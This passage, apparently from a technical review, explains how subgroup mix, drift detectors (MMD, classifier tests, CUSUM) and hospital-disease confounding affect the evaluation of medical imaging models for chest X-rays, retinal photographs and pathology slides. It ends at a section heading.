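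Averaging the subgroup AUROCs can avoid this problem, because it ignores pairs of patients from different groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider this appropriate when users rank people only against others in the same group. A radiology department that reads all its X-rays in order of the model's score needs the overall AUROC, because younger and older patients wait in the same queue.

In practice, the cross-group terms may nearly cancel. Kallus and Zhou tested a model of heart-disease risk on data from the Framingham study of residents of a Massachusetts town. AUROC was 0.768 within each sex. The model ranked sick men above healthy women with probability 0.795, but sick women above healthy men with probability 0.737, because men tended to get higher scores. These two probabilities average 0.766, almost the same as the AUROC within each sex. If the disease were equally common in both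 sexes, the overall AUROC would therefore stay between 0.767 and 0.768 whatever the proportion of men. If 20% of men and 10% of women had it, the range would be 0.768 to 0.773. Resampling to increase the proportion of men would barely change the AUROC, although the model scores the two sexes differently.

### Why the scores barely moved in Mississauga

Kore and colleagues found much the same with chest X-rays. When they enriched the target sample for one sex, age group, patient class or other category, AUROC usually barely changed. Sensitivity, positive predictive value, F1 and the Brier score also responded less than the drift detectors did. When they added more patients from one of the two hospitals, every overall score changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings changed more.

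Kore and colleagues attribute this mainly to averaging. The overall scores are macro-averages, the plain mean of the scores for each of the 14 findings. If F1 for one finding drops by 0.14 and the other 13 stay the same, the macro-average drops by only 0.01. If F1 for another finding rises by 0.14 at the same time, the macro-average doesn't change. They found AUROC and F1 the least responsive of the averaged scores. Each combines two simpler measures before the averaging over findings, so changes in those measures can also cancel out.

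Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, use macro-averages so that a few common findings don't dominate the result. But a hospital that relies on the model to find collapsed lungs needs the model's score for that finding.

The scores probably also stayed flat because some of the simulated shifts were small. Even at the strongest enrichment, the share of patients aged 65 and over rose by only 19 percentage points. A shift of that size would change overall accuracy by 3 points only if the model were about 16 points more or less accurate for this group than for younger patients. For patients aged 18–35, whose share rose by 47 points, a difference of just over 6 points would be enough. Flat scores for older patients are therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well for them.

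Rafferty and Rajan report differences between patient groups large enough to affect average performance when the patient mix changes. They trained a network to recognise six labels (five diseases and "no finding") on a public collection from Stanford, where 34% of the patients they used were women. Its average specificity was 80% for men and 57% for women. If the proportion of women rose to half and each label were equally common in both sexes, average specificity would fall by about 3.6 points (15.6% of the 23-point gap). Performance differed even more between age groups, but some of those figures are based on very little data. In a Spanish collection, the network's average AUROC was 0.682 for patients under 40 and 0.966 for those aged 40 to 64. The younger group must have supplied only about 130 test images, and the whole collection contained 48 images of collapsed lungs after the researchers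 had prepared it.

The larger changes in single-disease scores are also hard to interpret because few images show each disease. If 2% of 4,000 images show a certain finding, a sample contains about 80 of them, and a sensitivity near 50% will vary by five or six points from sample to sample. Kore and colleagues call scores for individual findings "very noisy" and tiring to track. They also left out any finding with too few predicted positives or negatives, so two averages may cover different findings. To check whether a single-disease score has really changed, a researcher can calculate the expected change from the whole pool, which contains sixty times as many images as one sample.

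Kore and colleagues found the Brier score no more useful than the other measures, even though it responds to wrong probabilities as well as wrong rankings. They suggest this is because their model was poorly calibrated from the start.

### Ranking and the shared threshold

A model can still rank images well in a new population but classify them poorly at its original threshold. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on American X-rays and tested it on the Spanish collection without changing its thresholds. Average AUROC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.913 to 0.895, but average specificity fell from 84% to 9%, so the network wrongly flagged about 91% of negative images on average.

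*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* examines whether groups of patients within one hospital differ in the same way. The researchers built 117 models, each to detect one of 13 findings in chest X-rays. Every model used a single threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of cases in a validation set. They compared White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino patients at one hospital in Boston and one at Stanford, but only the Boston data included enough patients from all four groups.

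None of the 117 models showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between these groups at either hospital. The false positive rate, the proportion of images without the finding that the model flags, differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 such images in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 28% of images without the finding for White patients and 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients. They detected 70% of cases in White patients and 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients. This is what one would expect if the models simply gave one group higher scores than the other. Adding a constant to every score in one group doesn't change that group's AUROC, but it does change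 which patients are above the threshold.

In a simulated shift, the false positive rate can change while AUROC stays the same. If the share of the Boston group with the most false alarms grew by 15 percentage points and the share of the group with the fewest shrank by the same amount, a typical model would produce about 1.8 more false alarms per 100 images without the finding.

These results depend on whether the test counts patients or images. Chance alone almost always produces some difference between the highest and lowest of several groups, even if the model treats them all alike, so the researchers resampled whole patients to estimate how large a difference to expect by chance. They checked the method by shuffling the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still reported a difference in false positive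 rates 52% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the test that resampled patients, which was close to the intended 5%.

The tests found no significant AUROC differences, but they could have missed moderate differences in how well the models rank each group. In Boston, the typical difference was 0.060, and a typical model would have needed a difference of about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. The comparison is better evidence that differences at the threshold are common than that the models rank all groups equally well.

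The results differed when test patients from all the hospitals were combined, with 40 of the 117 models showing a significant race difference in AUROC. The groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, and all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between groups.

Age was an exception to the general pattern. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate did in 116. A researcher who increases the share of older patients in a sample should therefore expect changes in how well a model ranks patients, as well as in its error rates at a given threshold, and a new threshold would not correct poorer ranking.

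### Changing the training patients instead

A model may perform differently across groups because of the patients it was trained on, and a simulation that keeps the model fixed cannot show this. Raumanns and colleagues tested for this effect in skin-lesion images by varying the training set and keeping the test set balanced. They trained networks on seven mixes of the sexes, from all men to all women, and on three mixes of ages. They repeated each experiment five times with different random selections of images.

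Differences in performance between the sexes largely followed the sex mix of the training data. The standard network did better on men when men were in the majority, about equally well on both sexes when the training set was balanced or mostly female, and somewhat better on women when it contained only women. By contrast, the networks did best on people aged 50 or under and generally worse on older groups, whatever the age mix of the training data. Collecting more images of older patients might therefore not close the gap.

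The age result needs caution. The training set skewed towards older people was half the size of the one skewed towards younger people, so the networks trained on it had less to learn from. Raumanns and colleagues also note that in the youngest group, malignant lesions came mostly from people near the upper age limit, while benign ones came from all ages. A network could have used signs of ageing skin to tell the two apart. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had so few repetitions. Their finding on sex also conflicts with an earlier test of a commercial skin-cancer program, which showed no significant difference between the sexes even though its training data were mostly male. The researchers suggest that the program's much larger training set, of more than 150,000 images, may explain the conflict.

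The three designs measure different things. Kore and colleagues' samples show what overall score a hospital would record if its patient mix changed. Comparing groups at a shared threshold shows whether an existing model makes different errors for different patients, and whether a new threshold might help. Varying the training mix shows whether different training data would have produced a fairer model. Raumanns and colleagues say they chose their balanced test set to measure bias, and that predicting performance in practice would require a test set with the same mix as the real population. Half the lesions in their test set were malignant, so a clinic would have to adjust for its own prevalence of malignancy, as well as its patients' age and sex, to forecast its results.

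## Testing drift detectors on enriched samples

A hospital can run a drift detector as soon as it has new images, because the detector, unlike a performance score, doesn't require diagnoses. Testing a detector on enriched samples shows how much the patient mix must change before the detector raises an alert.

### How a detector works

A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 values, too many for a direct comparison of a few thousand images. A detector therefore first compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers. For one detector, Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it from the compressed version. Theirs had been trained on four public X-ray collections and produced 512 numbers per image. For another, they used the diagnostic model's predicted probabilities for the 14 findings. This is known as black-box shift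 detection because it requires no access to the model's internals. A combined detector rescaled both lists and joined them.

The next step is to measure how far apart the two samples are. Kore and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two images, from 1 for identical lists of numbers down to almost 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are two images from the source sample, and y and y′ two from the target sample, then

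MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

When both samples come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the source sample, 0.62 within the target sample and 0.58 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. The kernel maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and MMD is the distance between the two samples' average points.

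Whether an MMD² of 0.06 is large depends on the kernel and the number of images, so the researcher runs a permutation test. She pools all the images, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this many times. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* describes a test with 200 images on each side and 999 random splits. If b of the splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. With b = 20, the p-value is 0.021, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the detector raises an alert.

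In a classifier test, the researcher instead trains a second network to tell source images from target images, then runs it on images it has not seen. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the network should do no better than chance. The test statistic is the network's average output for the unseen source images minus its average output for the unseen target images, and a permutation test again gives the p-value. The test needs no diagnoses, but it needs enough target images to train on and a new network for every comparison.

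### How much enrichment the Mississauga detectors needed

Kore and colleagues' combined detector was usually the most sensitive of the three, with the output-based one close behind. The combined detector picked up a 5% enrichment of patients aged 18–35, but needed 30% for inpatients and for patients aged 65 and over. Inpatients, the most common patient class, were easier to detect than the much rarer outpatients, which contradicted the researchers' initial suspicion that rare categories are easier to detect. The researchers did not establish why some categories were easier to detect than others.

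Part of the sixfold gap between the age groups arises because the dose is stated as the enrichment fraction ε, and the same ε raises a rare category's share more than a common one's.

| Category | Base share | Enrichment needed | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 4.7 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 11.4 points |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 12.9 points |

The last column, and the argument that follows, are not in Kore and colleagues' paper. They come from applying the mixture identity to its figures. The average point of a mixed group is the weighted average of its subgroups' average points, so the identity carries over to MMD. For a fixed kernel,

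MMD(P, Q) = ε(1 − p) × MMD(P_category, P_rest).

The distance to be detected equals the rise in the category's share multiplied by the distance between that category's images and everyone else's. All these samples had 4,000 images, so the MMD required for detection should be roughly the same each time. The youngest patients' images must then lie about 2.4 times (11.4/4.7) as far from the other patients' images as the oldest patients' do. The sixfold gap is a factor of about 2.5 from the arithmetic of shares multiplied by about 2.4 from the images. The second factor could be larger, because 5% was the smallest enrichment the researchers tried.

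The same reasoning helps explain the result for patient class. At any ε, the outpatients' share rises nearly twice as much as the inpatients' (0.81ε against 0.43ε). If outpatients are still harder to detect, their images must lie at most about half as far from everyone else's as inpatients' images do. That is plausible, since hospitals X-ray many of their sickest inpatients in bed.

Sample size mattered as much as the category. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector needed a 40% enrichment of men. With 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1, although samples of that size were enough to detect the arrival of COVID-19. The formula predicts roughly this, because chance variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to the number of images, while the true MMD² grows with the square of the rise in share. Detecting half the rise therefore takes about four times as many images. Cutting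 the sample from 4,000 images to 500 would raise the necessary enrichment by a factor of about √8, or 2.8, from 40% to 113%, which is impossible.

The Mississauga pool grew by about 130 usable X-rays a day, so a target sample of 4,000 represents about a month of imaging. A clinic that takes 20 a day would need more than six months, and Kore and colleagues warn that detection on this scale may come too late for a prompt response. Smaller institutions may have to test less often or accept less sensitive tests.

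The thresholds would also differ for a single test. Kore and colleagues plot the average p-value of ten draws. One draw with a p-value of 0.5 adds 0.05 to that average, so nearly every draw must have a small p-value before the average drops below 0.05. A hospital that ran the detector once might get an alert at a lower enrichment, but could not rely on getting one.

Compressing the images in a better way may save more time than using a larger sample. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* tested detectors on changes in the proportion of women in two chest X-ray collections. A detector that used only the outputs of a pneumonia model found fewer than 5% of these changes, no better than its false-alarm rate. Other detectors used images compressed by self-supervised encoders, networks that learn without diagnoses, here by matching altered copies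 of the same image. These detectors found 85% of the changes on average with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000. One of the changes, from 44% women to 25%, is about as large as the change that Kore and colleagues needed 4,000 images to detect, if about half their patients were men. Even an encoder trained only on everyday photographs worked well.

The two studies' results differed on detecting drift from model outputs, which worked nearly as well as the combined method in Mississauga. The Mississauga model gives probabilities for 14 findings, while the pneumonia model gives one for a single disease, and 14 probabilities probably contain more information about a patient's age, sex and build than one does.

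### Retinal photographs: easy shifts and a nearly invisible one

Koch and colleagues tested detectors on retinal photographs, with target samples drawn entirely from one category. They first trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and checked whether a change in patient mix could affect its performance. The model's sensitivity, the share of cases serious enough for referral that it detected, was 66% overall. By ethnic group, it ranged from 50% in Native American patients to 79% in Indian patients.

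The lowest figure is uncertain because it comes from 261 test images, of which only about 45 showed referable disease, judging by the reported accuracy and specificity. With so few cases, chance alone could move the sensitivity by about 15 points in either direction. The figure of 0.54 for White patients is less uncertain because it comes from 2,977 images. Koch and colleagues also say that their demonstration model would need recalibrating before clinical use.

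They compared a classifier test, an MMD test with a trained network as its kernel, and a test on the grading model's outputs. For each of the five disease grades, the output test finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves of predicted probability (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). The classifier test did best overall. The table gives the proportion of shifts it detected after training on 1,000 images.

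| Target sample contains only | 30 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images of lower quality | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For other eye diseases and for image quality, 500 training images were enough for perfect detection with 500 test images. For sex, the detection rates in the table are about what a detector would produce with no shift. The classifier test detected the all-female sample only after training on 30,000 images, at a rate of 0.79, and the other two methods never detected it. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so the network had to learn a very faint difference.

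Missing that shift would have done little harm, because the grading model had the same sensitivity (0.66) and specificity (0.98) in women and men. A clinic that began to see only women would have found the same proportion of referable cases as before. The shift towards patients with other eye diseases, which was easily detected, did change the model's results. Sensitivity was higher in these patients than in the rest (0.82 against 0.58), while specificity was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.98).

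### Why an alert does not establish harm

MMD measures how much the images have changed, but not whether the change makes a model's task harder or easier. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that detects tumours in microscope images of tissue. They used images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at three reference hospitals. At each of these two hospitals, MMD was about 25 times its normal level among batches from the reference hospitals. AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The share of tumour images was 50% at every hospital, so prevalence cannot explain the difference.

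*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* shows why an alert can be irrelevant to the model's predictions. In the chest X-ray networks it studies, the last layer turns 1,024 internal numbers into a handful of outputs, each a weighted sum. Because there are so few outputs, the internal numbers can change in many ways without changing any output. The researchers made six such changes, and every prediction stayed the same to many decimal places. A detector working on the internal numbers raised an alert for all six changes, while a detector working on the outputs raised none.

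They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. Detectors using the internal numbers raised alerts in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for those using the outputs. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while MMD on the internal numbers best predicted losses in AUROC. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of performance loss concerns it more before choosing a detector. Both models performed below the researchers' own minimum standard on these X-rays, so the rankings may not carry over to better models.

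The problem also occurs with tabular data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports that five standard detectors, including MMD, easily told new records from old in a dataset on hospital readmission of diabetes patients, although the model's loss of accuracy stayed below the study's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points.

One answer is to test for harm directly. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate two hypotheses that monitoring often mixes up. The first is that the data have the same distribution as before. The second is that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance τ:

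M_before − M_after ≤ τ,

where M is a measure such as accuracy and the hospital sets τ according to what matters clinically. If accuracy was 90% and τ is 5 points, the test raises an alert only when there is good evidence that accuracy has fallen below 85%. A harmless change in the patient mix, however obvious, should not trigger it. Dolin and colleagues would test the data first, then performance if the data have changed, and then search for the patient groups in which performance fell most. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA.

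The test for harm needs diagnoses for at least some of the new patients, but their scarcity was the reason for using a drift detector. Two papers describe methods meant to need fewer diagnoses or none. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that runs continuously, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, and stops when the model's running error has exceeded its original level by more than a tolerance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking how much alternative models disagree about the new patients, because disagreement should grow when predictions become unreliable and stay low when a shift is harmless. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the population has changed, which a hospital can hardly check without diagnoses.

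### Detectors are more sensitive to some groups than to others

Kore and colleagues see "a hint of inequity" in their results because every detector they tried was more sensitive to shifts in some groups than in others. Suppose a model is 20 percentage points less accurate for patients aged 65 and over than for everyone else. The older group's share would have to rise by 11.4 points before the combined detector reacted, and by then overall accuracy would have fallen by 2.3 points. If the model were instead equally weak in patients aged 18–35, the detector would react after a loss of 0.9 points. Chest X-ray models often do worse in older patients, so the detector is slowest to react to a shift that is more likely to do harm.

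The pattern was similar for retinal photographs. With a few hundred training images, the classifier test reliably detected samples made up entirely of one minority group (White, Asian or African-descent patients). It needed 2,000 to detect samples of only Latin American patients, who were the majority, and the other two methods failed to detect these samples. Koch and colleagues suggest that a sample drawn from a small minority looks almost like data from outside the original population. Minority samples are also easier to detect because filling a sample with one group raises a minority's share by far more than a majority's.

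Sex is a simpler case because it has only two recorded values. The distance between men's and women's images is the same in both directions, so a detector based on MMD should react differently to extra men and extra women only if their base shares differ. Kore and colleagues report a difference between the sexes. If their pool had nearly equal numbers of men and women, that difference is most likely due to chance in the sampling.

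Before relying on a drift detector, a hospital could run it on samples of its own records enriched for one group at a time, each with as many images as the hospital collects between tests. This would show the smallest rise in each group's share that the detector finds in, say, 80% of samples. Reporting that rise in percentage points would keep the comparison between groups fair.

### Identifying the kind of shift

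A drift detector's alert doesn't show what has changed, and different changes need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, offers a partial solution that uses resampling to remove a shift instead of simulating one. After an alert, the method uses the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is among the new patients. It then resamples the reference images to match that prevalence and runs the tests again.

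If the difference in the compressed images disappears after the adjustment, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images have changed, which the researchers call covariate shift. The method then checks the model's outputs. If these differed before the adjustment but not after it, the method classifies the shift as a change in both prevalence and images.

With 1,000 test images, the method correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts. With 500, it correctly identified more than 90% of changes in the proportion of women at all but one of the shift sizes tested. Combined changes in sex and prevalence were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 97% of them in one chest X-ray collection and 75% in the other. An ageing population usually causes this harder, combined type of shift, because it changes both how the images look and how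 common disease is.

The method cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in scanners, since both are covariate shifts. Its developers suggest adding information such as age and sex, which would help only with characteristics that the hospital records.

A study by FDA researchers shows how easily people can attribute an alert to the wrong cause. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) built a detector from American X-rays, mostly of adults, and tested it on children's X-rays from another collection. It flagged 85.4% of the children's X-rays, but also 85.2% of the X-rays in a general collection from a Spanish hospital. The children's images could have stood out because of the patients' age, the hospital or the equipment, and Zamzmi and colleagues warn against concluding that demographics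 caused the alert.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same shift as a change in the population. They propose reproducing the observed change from both causes in older data with known outcomes, to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. Simulated shifts can therefore be used to investigate an alert as well as to test the detector beforehand.

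Unlike Dolin and colleagues, the UK expert group whose views Rotalinti and colleagues report would start by checking whether performance has deteriorated. It would then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally review how staff assign diagnoses. That order suits a hospital that gets its diagnoses quickly. Where diagnoses take months, a test on the data is the only early warning available. The group expects its procedure to rank likely causes but does not claim that it proves one.

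### False alarms

In Koch and colleagues' control runs, all three methods had false-alarm rates close to 5%, the rate expected for a single test at a threshold of p < 0.05.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that tests once a day for 30 days at the 5% significance level, with independent samples and no real change, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 30 tests would need a p-value below 0.0017. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on income data with five common methods. The correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. Dolin and colleagues recommend that hospitals running many monitors at once use newer procedures that control the proportion of alerts that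 are false and stay valid however often someone checks the results.

A strict significance threshold can also prevent a permutation test from ever raising an alert. With 999 random permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A hospital that tested each of 14 findings separately every day for a month would run 420 tests, and the threshold corrected for multiple testing would be about 0.0001. No shift, however large, could then raise an alert unless the hospital increased the number of permutations to about 8,400.

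Related images also cause false alarms, so *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* keeps the four mammograms from each examination together whenever it splits the data at random. Its output-based detector still raised slightly more false alarms than expected on mammograms, which the researchers attribute to small samples in which some breast density categories are rare.

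Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, avoid treating each day as a separate test. Zamzmi and colleagues used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If x is the day's average distance from the reference images and μ its normal value, the running total is

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ − k),

where k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold, commonly four standard deviations. If every day's value is one standard deviation too high, S grows by half a standard deviation a day and passes the threshold on the ninth day, although no single day looks unusual. A second total tracks changes in the other direction. In a simulated stream of 100 X-rays a day, the chart quickly detected a rise in the proportion of children's images from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. It also raised some false alarms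 before the rise.

A higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *KAISEN* (2026) reports tests of CUSUM monitoring on clinical risk models. In a small trial, raising the threshold eventually removed every false alarm but lengthened the average detection delay from 1.25 to 5.25 monitoring periods. In the main experiment, the monitor detected 40 of 48 simulated shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. All three cohorts had the same threshold, which was too sensitive for the first and not sensitive enough for the second.

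## Institution as a category: what a hospital label contains

Sex and age are characteristics of a patient, whereas a hospital label records where the patient was treated. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols, image compression, patient mix and labelling practices among the things that vary between hospitals. Referral patterns, staffing, record systems and the prevalence of disease vary too. A researcher who increases hospital A's share of a sample changes all of these together.

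In Castro and colleagues' notation, where Z is the patient's anatomy and X the image, the difference between hospitals A and B is

P_A(Z)P_A(X | Z) − P_B(Z)P_B(X | Z) = [P_A(Z) − P_B(Z)]P_A(X | Z) + P_B(Z)[P_A(X | Z) − P_B(X | Z)].

The part with the difference in Z is the change that would result if hospital A's equipment imaged B's patients instead of its own. The rest is the further change if those patients were then imaged on B's equipment. Enrichment multiplies the sum by ε(1 − p) and cannot separate the two parts, because the pool contains no images of B's patients taken on A's equipment.

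### How recognisable a hospital is

The classic study of this problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

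Several differences between the hospitals help explain those figures. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The researchers could not tell how much each difference contributed.

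A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images and 95.6% of Indiana's. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

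Even one hospital can contain several such bundles. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency department images with no errors in 6,254 cases. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked at the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department).

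Later studies found the same in other collections. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network that told four public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They used only images taken from back to front, so the direction of the X-ray can't explain the result. Age and sex can't explain it either, because they overlap far too much between the collections to identify the source of nearly every image. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that a network could tell some collections apart perfectly from a central crop of just 8 by 8 pixels. Tuwani and Beam's *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* (2023) reports a mean AUROC of 0.94 for classifiers that distinguished hospitals by their intensive-care records rather than images.

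### Cohorts with an engineered link between hospital and disease

Recognising the hospital helps a model predict a disease if one hospital has many more cases than another. Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

The combined figure is higher because it includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. In about three-quarters of all pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Let a be the share of sick patients, and b the share of healthy patients, who come from the hospital with more disease. If pairs from the same hospital count as ties, worth half a point each, ranking by hospital alone gives

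AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the test cases with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai case above all the others, without using the images, therefore gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this kind of ranking.

The jointly trained network had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, reported as a significant drop from its combined score of 0.931. But 0.815 is no worse than the network's performance within either of its own hospitals, so much of the apparent drop comes from the inflated combined score.

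To test the explanation, the researchers drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and men and women had pneumonia equally often. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The researchers trained a new network on each cohort.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network's AUROC, both hospitals | Network's AUROC, Indiana |
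|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The values in the middle column were calculated with the formula above, not taken from the paper, assuming that the test images had the same prevalences as the rest of the cohort.

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the gap in prevalence between the training hospitals widened in either direction, the network's score there rose. The scanners, protocols and each hospital's share of the images were the same in every cohort, so the rise must come from the link between hospital and disease. The evidence that this link hurt performance in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia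 and the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain why ordinary training produces this behaviour. Training rewards calibrated predictions, so a network learns the prevalence of disease in every group it can recognise. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The patient's risk is 51% at Mount Sinai, where the prevalence is 34.2%, and 2.4% at the NIH, where it is 1.2%. Both predictions are right for their own hospital, but the network has not learned the prevalence at a third.

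Kina and Petersen tested their account on chest drains rather than hospitals. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of those without. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.226 where only one was present. Recalibrating its outputs to the same disease prevalence, separately for images with and without drains, brought both figures to 0.73, so the network had also learned real signs of disease. The same correction could work for known hospitals, but a new hospital would first have to supply diagnoses for the recalibration.

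### Successors in pathology

The closest recent counterpart to the engineered cohorts uses microscope slides. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested six pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on tissue images to turn each image into a list of numbers. The researchers trained small classifiers on these numbers for four diagnostic tasks, each with slides from two hospitals.

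Researchers strengthened the link between diagnosis and hospital in five steps, keeping the number of training slides fixed. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. With two equally common diagnoses and two hospitals that contribute equal numbers of slides, a V of 0.5 means that a given diagnosis appears in 75% of one hospital's slides and 25% of the other's. A similar link occurs in real data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, where Zech and colleagues' figures give a V of about 0.49.

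Hospital and diagnosis were never linked in the test slides, unlike in the test images from Zech and colleagues' two training hospitals, so relying on the hospital could not raise the score. In most cases, accuracy fell as the link in the training data grew stronger. With the same type of classifier, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two diagnoses) averaged 85% for the best foundation model and 67% for the worst over the whole range of V and the four tasks. ComBat, a standard correction that removes each hospital's typical offset and scale from the numbers, lowered average balanced accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and task. Carretero and colleagues note that their design limited the number of training slides and covered only two hospitals at a time.

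Other studies help explain the losses. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy from the numbers one foundation model produced for each image, but the type of cancer with only 83%. When a simple classifier based on this model chose the wrong cancer type, the most similar training image of that wrong type came from the patient's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

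*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 models tested. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, describes a case where a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had associated the hospital with healthy tissue.

Pathologists can also separate the effect of the laboratory from that of the patient, which is harder to do with X-rays, because a laboratory can scan one slide several times. Kömen and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers used different stains and scanners on the same slides. The numbers the foundation models produced varied substantially, even though the patients were the same. The experiment did not cover other differences between laboratories, such as how they preserve tissue and how thickly they cut it.

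### Seven hospitals in Toronto

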